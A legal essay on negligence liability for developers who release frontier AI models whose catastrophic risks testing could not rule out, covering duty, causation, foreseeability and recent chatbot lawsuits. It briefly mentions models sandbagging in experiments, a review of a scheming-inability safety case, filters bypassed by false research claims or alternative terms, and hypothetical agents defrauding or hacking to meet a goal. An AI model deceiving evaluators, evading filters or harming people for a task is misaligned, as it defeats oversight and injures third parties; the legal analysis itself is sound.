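# Negligence liability for releasing frontier AI models whose catastrophic risks were not ruled out

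## What negligence law asks, and what a risk not ruled out is

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing injury by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, it applies by default to almost any activity that endangers other people, including building artificial intelligence. It is unusually difficult to apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before release, developers test these models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Sometimes the tests don't settle whether a model has such an ability, and the developer releases it anyway, usually with extra safeguards. If mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage followed, a court would have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care in releasing the model.

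Courts have few precedents for that decision. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reported that there was little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. State and federal courts have since begun to hear a first large group of suits, which Ramakrishnan surveys in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but many concern injuries to individuals, such as suicides that a chatbot allegedly encouraged.

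### The elements of a claim

The injured person who sues, the plaintiff, has to establish every element of negligence. Scholars divide the claim into four or five elements, as Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). With causation split in two, the list runs:

- Duty of care: the legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid injuring certain people in certain ways. Modern courts define it broadly and defendants seldom contest it, though courts do hold that some people owe no duty at all. A passer-by, for instance, generally has no duty to rescue a stranger.
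- Breach: a failure to take reasonable care, which is the care a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances. A developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and it cannot simply point to the habits of its industry if the whole industry is lax. Nor does the standard require it to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet established.
- Factual causation: the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's careless conduct.
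- Scope of liability, which many courts call proximate cause: the limit that confines liability to harms arising from the risks that made the conduct negligent.
- Injury: in the standard case, bodily harm or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence.

Several of these elements involve foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have recognised a risk of that general kind of harm at the time of its decision. Exactly how the injury happened matters much less.

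The plaintiff must prove her claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not to be true. This threshold is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It applies to the plaintiff's claim at trial, not to the odds of a catastrophe when the developer released its model. She must show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care, but she can do so without showing that a catastrophe was probable, because a reasonable firm may well take precautions against an event that it thinks unlikely.

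The judge decides questions of law, including whether the defendant owed a duty, and can dismiss a suit whose allegations or evidence could not support a verdict. If the case gets past the judge, the jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A ruling that there is no duty has a much wider effect than a verdict for the defendant because it bars a whole category of claims rather than resolving one dispute. Most viable claims settle before either a ruling or a verdict.

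Negligence law in the United States is mainly state common law, which judges develop case by case and legislatures can change by statute. Each of the 50 states has its own version, and these share a core but can differ sharply on contested questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states may split over a developer's liability for what its users do, much as they have split over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

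Strict liability and products liability often come up alongside negligence. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, using some strict rules and some that resemble negligence. It is unsettled whether either applies to frontier AI. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, and Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

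Some guidance may come from the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Courts frequently cite its summaries of tort law. In October 2024, ALI approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to derive principles from existing tort doctrine. The work is unfinished, and ALI scheduled a meeting for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft.

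### How a developer comes to release a model it could not clear

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each capability level triggers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by over 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Before releasing a new model, the company checks it against these levels.

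Testers have to check indirectly whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because asking people to make a pathogen with its help would be dangerous and could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that resemble parts of the dangerous work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or answering questions about failed laboratory procedures. In an uplift study, they compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

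Even impressive evaluation results can leave it unclear how much a model would help an attacker. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures, and some experts believe these barriers remain significant for novices. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, though their samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. A more recent study found that a model without safeguards helped substantially with proxy tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether evaluations of this kind underestimate or overestimate the danger.

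A developer in this position can test further, but testing takes time, and a firm that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious rival. In 2025, several developers instead released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The inability argument

A developer can make an inability argument, which claims that its model is safe to release because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this claim breaks down into capability "red lines", with evidence for each that the system has not crossed it.

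*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a chain of reasoning for concluding that a model could not be used to cause a catastrophe, and every step must hold. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those strategies. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of people performing the task. It must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability later through new tools or modifications, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers would be.

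The argument is still strong for weak models. GPT-2, an early language model, was so far from any dangerous capability that errors in the testing hardly mattered. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety. They consider the argument poorly suited to more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

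Once the margin has gone, a developer has to argue that the controls around the model prevent it from causing the harm. Filters that block questions about weapons are one such control. A company that adds filters because it could not rule out a capability is now relying on the filters rather than on the model's inability. Researchers have bypassed such filters by claiming to do legitimate research or by using alternative terms for a substance.

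### Failing to find a capability and proving its absence

A few successes are enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot is much harder because the test itself may have caused a failure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a finding by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that models which fail a task with a bare prompt often succeed once testers give them better tools and instructions. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was tested. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that testing behaviour can establish a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, unless one assumes that the model cooperates.

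Rarity makes matters worse even with a cooperative model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research lab, calculates how much a clean test result should change anyone's mind. Suppose that an unacceptably risky model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts and an acceptable one to half that fraction. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the risky one shrink by the factor

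((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

Suppose someone starts at even odds that the model is the risky one, then sees clean results on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. If p is 1 in 100, the probability that the model is risky falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If p is 1 in 1,000, it falls only to about 44 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it barely changes. Even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds when p is below roughly 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with biological weapons is so rare, because the true rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

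By the same arithmetic, some tests are worth much more than others. Suppose a procedure draws out harm nine times in ten from a risky model but only once in ten from a safe one. If one run draws out no harm, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. These rates are illustrative, and no one has shown that a test for pathogen assistance achieves them. The value of further testing still depends on how well the test separates dangerous models from safe ones, and asking more questions of a similar kind may add very little.

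Other safety-critical industries support such claims with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment as well as testing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws this contrast in criticising Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to deceive its overseers. The reviewers objected that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests were enough. Their objection also applies to inability arguments about biology.

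Weak tests create uncertainty, but they "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Benchmarks can also overstate what a model achieves in practice. A risk not ruled out is thus one that testing has shown neither to exist nor to be acceptably small. Whether a risk is acceptably small depends on a choice of threshold as well as a measurement. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment, and recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

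### Laws on conduct and laws on disclosure

Negligence law leaves that choice to a jury after the harm has occurred, but a legislature can make it beforehand by enacting a conduct standard, a statutory rule on how safely a developer must act. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". "Critical harm", like "catastrophic risk" in other laws, refers to mass casualties or very large property damage, though the thresholds differ between laws.

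A disclosure statute, such as California's SB 53 or the final version of New York's RAISE Act, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports but does not set an acceptable level of risk. A developer that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it faithfully may satisfy such a statute, but under a conduct standard it would still have to defend the framework as good enough. The type of law also affects a later negligence suit, because courts often treat the violation of a statute meant to prevent the harm that occurred as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

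### A hypothetical release

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new frontier model for biological risk before release. The tests do not show that the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but they cannot rule out that it would help substantially. The developer could spend four more weeks testing and could install stronger safeguards, but it chooses to do neither. It releases the model with filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. A year later, a user of the model causes mass casualties in an attack with a pathogen. Nobody yet knows what the extra testing would have found, whether the stronger safeguards would have stopped the user, or how much the model contributed to the attack.

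## Who could sue: injury, duty of care and causation

A developer can release a model carelessly and owe nobody damages, because a negligence claim requires an injury. In the hypothetical, the release slightly raises the risk of infection for millions of people, but none of them can sue for compensation that day. Victims can first claim damages a year later, when they start to fall ill. A court order requiring precautions in advance, which plaintiffs sought against OpenAI in 2026, is a separate remedy with its own requirements.

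### Injury

The attack would also expose many people to the pathogen without making them ill. American courts usually reject claims from such people. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a pipefitter who had worked in clouds of asbestos dust but had no symptoms could not recover for his fear of cancer under the federal statute on railway workers' injuries. Some states let exposed people recover the cost of medical check-ups before any illness appears, but others, including Michigan, do not. In England, the House of Lords decided in 2007 that the symptomless plaques asbestos can leave on the lining of the lungs are not an injury for which anyone can sue.

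In the hypothetical, survivors who fell ill could sue for their own injuries, and families of the dead could sue under wrongful-death statutes, which every state has. People who were exposed but stayed healthy could, at most, sue for medical monitoring.

### A wide duty for physical harm

People who suffer physical harm rarely have trouble establishing a duty of care. Justice Cuéllar (2019), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, set out the state's rule. When carelessness injures a person or damages property, judges presume that the defendant owed a duty and then ask whether policy justifies an exception. They consider factors including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, how much a duty would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available. They decide this for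 a whole category of conduct and leave the details of the particular case to the jury.

A developer facing thousands of death claims would probably ask for an exception. It could argue that no insurer would cover such losses, and that a duty to guard against users' crimes would keep useful models off the market. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges have limited companies' liability for large-scale harm on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair or undesirable. But the same list of factors includes the policy of preventing future harm, which weighs heavily when the harm is mass death. The victims of a pathogen, however numerous, are also identifiable people with an ordinary physical injury. They would probably meet this requirement.

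### Money lost without physical damage

The duty is much narrower when the plaintiff has lost only money. A gas storage facility outside Los Angeles leaked for four months from October 2015, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when their customers left, but none claimed injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court rejected their suit. Justice Cuéllar wrote that the company had a duty to guard against physical harm but not against "purely economic losses".

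The court mainly worried that such claims have no natural stopping point. The plaintiffs wanted to represent every business within five miles of the leak. The court saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles, or to refuse the suppliers and employees of either. It also noted that a business can insure its own limited losses more easily than a gas company can insure against everyone's. New York's highest court had reached the same conclusion after part of an office tower collapsed and closed several blocks of midtown Manhattan. The main exception is New Jersey, whose supreme court let an airline sue over a railroad fire that had shut its terminal for twelve hours, but other states have declined to follow.

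California does allow a claim where the plaintiff and defendant had a "special relationship", meaning the defendant was carrying out a transaction intended to benefit the plaintiff. A restaurant could therefore sue its landlord's contractor for finishing the renovation of the premises late.

These rules could prevent many victims of a cyber catastrophe from recovering their losses. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to disable a payment network and parts of the power grid for a week. The family of a patient who died when a hospital lost power could base a claim on physical harm, as could the owner of a factory whose furnaces the outage wrecked. Shops that could not take payments would have lost only income, as would their suppliers and the staff they sent home. In most states, these shops, suppliers and staff could not recover in negligence, even if their losses ran to billions of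 dollars and the developer had plainly been careless.

Cuéllar expressed no view on whether the line-drawing problems persist in cyberspace, which leaves some room for argument about computers. He pointed to *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. But those employees had given the employer their data as a condition of their jobs. A shop that lost a week's sales to a cyberattack has no such connection to the developer of the model the attacker used.

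The hypothetical pathogen attack would divide victims in the same way. Restaurants and airlines that lost business during a quarantine would have no claim unless they could show physical damage, although their combined losses might be very large.

Similar limits apply to emotional harm. A plaintiff with no physical injury can generally recover only in narrow circumstances, for instance if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate physical danger or if she witnessed the death of a close relative. A parent who watched a child die of the infection might qualify in some states, but someone who spent months at home afraid of catching it would not.

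### The remedial black-hole problem

Narrow duties create a further gap when an AI system does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that is told by a user to keep an online business profitable and defrauds a stranger to do so. If a human employee had committed the fraud, the stranger could sue the employee for deceit, but she cannot sue the model. She cannot sue its developer in negligence either, because her loss is purely economic and the developer had no duty to protect strangers from such losses. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem. He says existing doctrine treats the developer much like a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and chatters about share prices, and who owes nothing to a listener who loses money by acting on the chatter.

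A general duty to avoid causing economic or emotional harm would close the gap, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would be much too broad. Developers might become liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to. Even a duty limited to fraud would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil turned to online crime. He instead proposes a duty specific to artificial agents, which would require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them.

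He argues that many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, so they should not be able to deny responsibility for it in court. He concedes that this is not a standard estoppel argument, because a victim would struggle to show that she had relied on the promise.

Courts would first have to adopt this duty, and it would fill only part of the gap. It would help people whose bank accounts an AI agent had emptied, but it would do little for the shops in the payment-network example, where a human planned the crime and used the model as a tool. Even if an agent had carried out that attack by itself, a court would have to decide how far the duty extended along the chain of customers and suppliers. The victims of the pathogen need the new duty less, since the ordinary duty already covers physical injury.

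### Where products liability stops

Plaintiffs often plead products liability as well as negligence, because some of its rules do not require proof of carelessness. But products liability applies to products that a business sells or distributes, and a model can cause a catastrophe without any sale. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company whose researchers test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes and damages machines around the world, although no customer has used the model. A thief might also steal a model's weights, the learned numerical values that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it, or the developer might post them online for free.

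Ramakrishnan expects products liability not to cover internal use, theft, or many free releases. Negligence can apply to all of them, because the duty to take reasonable care extends to everyone a risky activity might foreseeably injure, even if nobody bought anything. The question of breach is then whether the company tested the model carelessly or guarded its weights poorly.

Products liability also often measures safety by what consumers expect, which can leave bystanders without a remedy. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer of the kind of fertiliser the bombers used. Their products claim failed because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer could similarly argue that its model did what a biologist would want.

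Before reaching such arguments, a court has to decide whether the model is a product. The best-known AI decision on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character A.I. app. The defendants argued that the app was a service. The court held that it was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions within it. It reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

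The court also let her negligence claim proceed. Under Florida law, a duty arises when an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others and the defendant can control that risk. The court found that releasing the app to the public, as Garcia described it, met this test. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

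*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so it assumed Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 it refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties then agreed to settle, together with those in four related cases, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeal court had reviewed the reasoning. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report of the settlement.

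In the hypothetical case, the victims would call the weak filters a design defect, and the developer would reply that any harm came from the information in the model's answers. *Garcia* partly supports both sides. The victims could avoid this dispute by suing for negligence, where liability would depend on whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model, however the law classifies it.

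### Whether the model made a difference

Factual causation is likely to be the hardest threshold question in the hypothetical. Under the but-for test, what the plaintiff must prove depends on which careless act she alleges.

A plaintiff who complains that the developer skipped four weeks of testing must show that the tests would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the results, that its new safeguards would have stopped the attacker, and that he would not have succeeded another way. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that a case can be weak even when each step is plausible.

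Under English law, she might not have to prove one of the steps. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords accepted that a doctor who carelessly fails to attend a patient cannot escape liability by saying that the treatment would have been careless anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer could not argue that it would have ignored alarming test results. With three steps left to prove, the probability rises to about 51 per cent, just over the threshold.

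The causal chain is shorter if the plaintiff claims that the developer failed to install stronger safeguards that already existed. It is shortest if she claims that the developer should not have released the model at all, since she then needs to show only that the attacker would have failed without the model. But this kind of carelessness is also the hardest to prove, because she must persuade a jury that no reasonable developer would have released it.

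Whichever version she picks, the developer will argue that the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. Textbooks, search engines and rival models all contain information about biology. The question for the jury is how much this particular model added, and uplift studies could provide some evidence. Let p₀ be the share of novices who complete a dangerous task using only other sources, and p₁ the share who complete it when they also have the model. If the model never hinders anyone, the share of successful users who needed it is

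(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The share of successful users who needed the model exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the success rate. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 15 per cent with it, only a third of the successful users needed it. If 25 per cent succeed with it, 60 per cent of them needed it. Some American courts have used the same reasoning in drug cases. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk.

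A model could therefore increase the total danger considerably and still not be the probable cause of any one attack. These figures would also be misleading if the attacker was more skilled than the people in the study, or if the study used a proxy task that was easier than the real work. Evidence about the attacker would be more persuasive. His chat logs might show that he was stuck on one step for weeks and solved it the day after the model explained his mistake. A developer that hosts its own model may have such records, but it would have none if the attacker had downloaded the weights and run the model on his own computer.

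### Several models used together

An attacker might use one company's model to plan the work and another's to solve laboratory problems. If he needed both, each model is a cause of the harm, and the victims can sue both developers. Neither developer can avoid liability by pointing out that the other's model was also necessary.

The but-for test works badly when an attacker received complete instructions from each of two models, because each developer could say that the attack would have happened without its own model. Courts avoid this result by treating each of two sufficient causes as a cause, as they do when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

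The case is different if the attacker used only one model but could have switched to an equally capable rival. The rival then contributed nothing to the harm, and the first developer can argue that, if refused, the attacker would have done the same harm with the rival model. On a strict reading of the but-for test, that argument succeeds if the jury believes it. But it would also let careless developers escape liability by pointing to one another, so a court might resist it, for instance by requiring solid proof that the attacker would have switched and succeeded.

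Sometimes nobody will know which developer's model supplied the crucial step in an attack. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not fired the shot. Victims of the attack could ask a court to apply the same rule to the developers, but they would first have to show that all of them had been careless, so the rule would be of little use if only one had been.

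### Criminal misuse and negligent entrustment

Even if the attack would have failed without the model, the developer would argue that the attacker's decision to commit mass murder was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. The court accepted this argument and rejected the negligence claim in the Oklahoma City fertiliser case, holding that the manufacturer could not have foreseen the bombing. In *McCarthy v. Olin Corp.* (1997), victims of a shooting on a commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's hollow-point bullets, and a federal appeals court held that under New York law the company owed them no duty.

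The modern trend is less favourable to defendants. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let a third party's misuse cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. This makes sense where the conduct was careless because it created a danger of misuse. For example, a burglary hardly excuses a security firm that left the building unlocked. The developer in the hypothetical is in a similar position, since it installed filters against the kind of misuse that occurred. It is a separate question whether the developer should have foreseen that the misuse would succeed, when no test had shown that the model could help.

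The attacker's fault may still reduce what the developer pays. In California, a defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering, and a jury could assign most of the blame to the attacker. Florida's supreme court, however, held in 1997 that a shop accused of inadequate security could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman who had shot a customer in its car park.

Negligent entrustment is a more specific claim, against someone who supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The thing need not be defective, so Ramakrishnan counts careless entrustment of a dangerous model among the harms that negligence can cover and products liability may not. Courts have not tested whether giving someone access to a model on the developer's own servers counts as supplying a thing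 in this sense.

The claim depends on what the developer knew about the user. A developer with millions of anonymous customers knows almost nothing about most of them, so the victims in the hypothetical would have a weak case if the attacker had behaved like any other customer. Their case would be much stronger if he had repeatedly triggered the filters and the developer had left his account open. It would also be stronger if the developer had sold him a version with fewer safeguards without verifying his identity.

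Lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve facts of this kind. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April, and seven families sued that month, according to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026).

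### The Florida State University suits

Lawsuits over a shooting in Florida raise several of these questions. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about when and where he would find the most victims, and about guns and ammunition, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI in May 2026 for wrongful death, gross negligence, products liability and failure to warn, among other claims. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

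Chabba's family alleges that the accused man sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that it encouraged his delusions and kept him engaged. According to CyberScoop, they also say that his questions, taken together, gave reason to suspect a plan to cause harm, possibly at the university. That allegation resembles the argument for negligent entrustment because it concerns what OpenAI should have known about one user.

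When the family sued, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers anyone could have found in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity. This is partly a causation argument, because if the gunman could easily have found out elsewhere when the campus was busy, ChatGPT's answer may have made no difference. OpenAI's reply does not address the claim that months of conversation strengthened his resolve, which no search engine would have done in the same way.

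OpenAI has since asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. It argued in a motion that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). In October it moved to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). One victim's widow has answered that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a shield, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The plaintiffs amended some of the complaints, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had moved to dismiss those too, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

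OpenAI has some support from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court, partly out of concern for free speech, refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopaedia. Unlike a printed book, a chatbot answers follow-up questions and adapts to its user, but how much this matters in law is unsettled.

If OpenAI wins on the ground that a developer is not responsible for criminal use of factual information, the victims in the hypothetical would face a serious obstacle, at least in Florida. They could argue that their case is stronger on causation, because detailed help with a failed laboratory procedure is much harder to find than the busiest hour on a campus. Their claim would also mainly challenge the decision to release the model, so they would not need to show that the developer could have spotted this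 particular attacker.

### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

In both cases a person decided to attack. An AI agent might instead cause harm that nobody intended, for example by hacking into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. Its developer might argue that the AI acted on its own and that no human is to blame.

California no longer allows that argument. Under AB 316, a 2025 law that is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The law does not create a new duty or make developers strictly liable, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of her claim. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and argue that someone else shares the fault.

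A developer that is not allowed to argue that the model acted autonomously may still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it to act as it did. The two defences can be similar, but the second depends on what the developer knew or should have found out, which makes the developer's test results and internal warnings relevant.

AB 316 would hardly affect the hypothetical pathogen case. A human attacker used the model for advice in that case, so the developer would have no reason to blame the model's autonomy. It would instead blame the attacker, point to the other sources he could have used, and say that its tests had never shown that the model could help him.

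## Whether harm from an unproven capability is foreseeable

A developer that says its tests never showed the model could help an attacker is arguing that the harm was not foreseeable. Nobody is negligent for failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would not have recognised. But this developer had thought of the risk, tested for the ability and could not rule it out. To decide whether that makes the harm foreseeable, a court would have to reason from older cases in which anaesthetists, ships' engineers and asbestos manufacturers said they could not have known of a danger.

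### Duty, breach and scope of liability

Foreseeability can matter to duty, to breach and to scope of liability, and it does a different job in each.

The judge decides duty, and in California and Florida foreseeability is part of that decision. The American Law Institute disapproves of this in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, its current summary of the law on accidental injury. As Zipursky (2009) explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, the Institute's reason is that how foreseeable an injury was depends on the facts of the case, which are for the jury. On this view, a judge who finds no duty because the injury was unforeseeable has really decided breach and called it duty. Zipursky criticises much of the Restatement's approach to foreseeability, but he agrees that judges sometimes take over the jury's job in this way.

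Some states have followed the Institute. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), an Iowa couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a gravel road. A storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved and rolled his car. The trial judge ruled that the couple owed him no duty because they could not have foreseen the accident. The Supreme Court of Iowa reversed, removed foreseeability from the test for duty and sent the case back for trial. In Iowa, then, a developer could avoid trial on foreseeability grounds only if no reasonable juror could find biological misuse foreseeable. In California or Florida, it could at least argue to the judge that it owed no duty because the misuse was unforeseeable.

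The jury usually decides breach. Section 3 of the Restatement lists the main factors: "the foreseeable likelihood that the person's conduct will result in harm", the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions. The word "foreseeable" excludes hindsight, so the jury asks how likely and severe the harm would have seemed to a reasonable person beforehand, even if the actual risk was different. A defendant can be in breach without having thought of the risk. According to the Restatement's comments, as Zipursky reports them, reasonable care sometimes also includes finding out how likely an injury is.

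The final wording of section 29, reproduced in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), limits a defendant's liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In the usual example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop a gun, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that the gun might go off.

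This rule would matter to a developer that tests well for some dangers and badly for others. If it skips its biological tests and a user then sabotages a power grid with the model's help, the victims could not base their claim on the missing tests, even if the sabotage was foreseeable. They would have to show that the developer was also careless about cyberattacks.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

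The harm must be of a foreseeable kind, but it need not happen in a foreseeable way. According to Steenson (2023), a law professor, the question under the Restatement is whether the harm was "of the same general type" as the one that made the conduct wrongful. The leading British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole. This set off an explosion that nobody could have expected, and the boy was badly burned. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

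The victims therefore would not have to show that the developer could have predicted which organism the attacker would choose or which laboratory problem the model would solve. They would describe the harm broadly, as mass illness from a pathogen that a user made with the model's help. The developer would prefer a narrower description, such as help with one procedure that its testers had no reason to suspect. The broad description would probably prevail because developers use it themselves. Their safety frameworks refer to novices making biological weapons, and this developer had installed filters to prevent that.

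Foreseeability is harder to establish when an AI agent causes harm that no human intended. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI's autonomy obscures the foreseeability on which liability depends, because the people involved set only a general goal and the system chose the steps. This argument is limited somewhat by the rule that only the general type of harm must be foreseeable. If a developer had seen its agents break into computers to finish their tasks, it could foresee damage from hacking without knowing which computer would be next. It would be harder to show that a developer could foresee a kind of harm that no test or expert had ever suggested.

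### Judging by the knowledge of the day

In *Thompson*, the Iowa court adopted the Restatement's position that the jury must assess the risk as it stood at the time of the alleged negligence. If the plaintiff claims that the developer should not have released the model, that time is the date of release, and what scientists learned between the release and a later attack does not count.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. Victims could therefore also argue that keeping the model available after new evidence appeared was a separate, later act of carelessness. If the developer had published the weights, it could not recall them, so victims would have to rely mainly on what it knew or should have known when it published them.

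The classic English authority is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a Court of Appeal case about two men who were left paralysed from the waist down after receiving spinal anaesthetics for minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital in October 1947. The hospital kept the anaesthetic in sealed glass tubes stored in phenol, a disinfectant, to avoid infecting patients. Phenol had seeped into the tubes through cracks too fine to see.

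The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous. He also knew that glass could crack, and he checked every tube before using it. He did not know that phenol could get through a crack he couldn't see. Competent anaesthetists in 1947 generally did not know this either, and a textbook first drew the British profession's attention to it in 1951. The court held that he was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

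Some hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour so that any leak would show, and Dr Graham could have arranged this just by asking a nurse. But he had never heard of the practice and had no reason to think he needed it. Negligence law does not require even an easy precaution against a risk that a reasonable person would not recognise.

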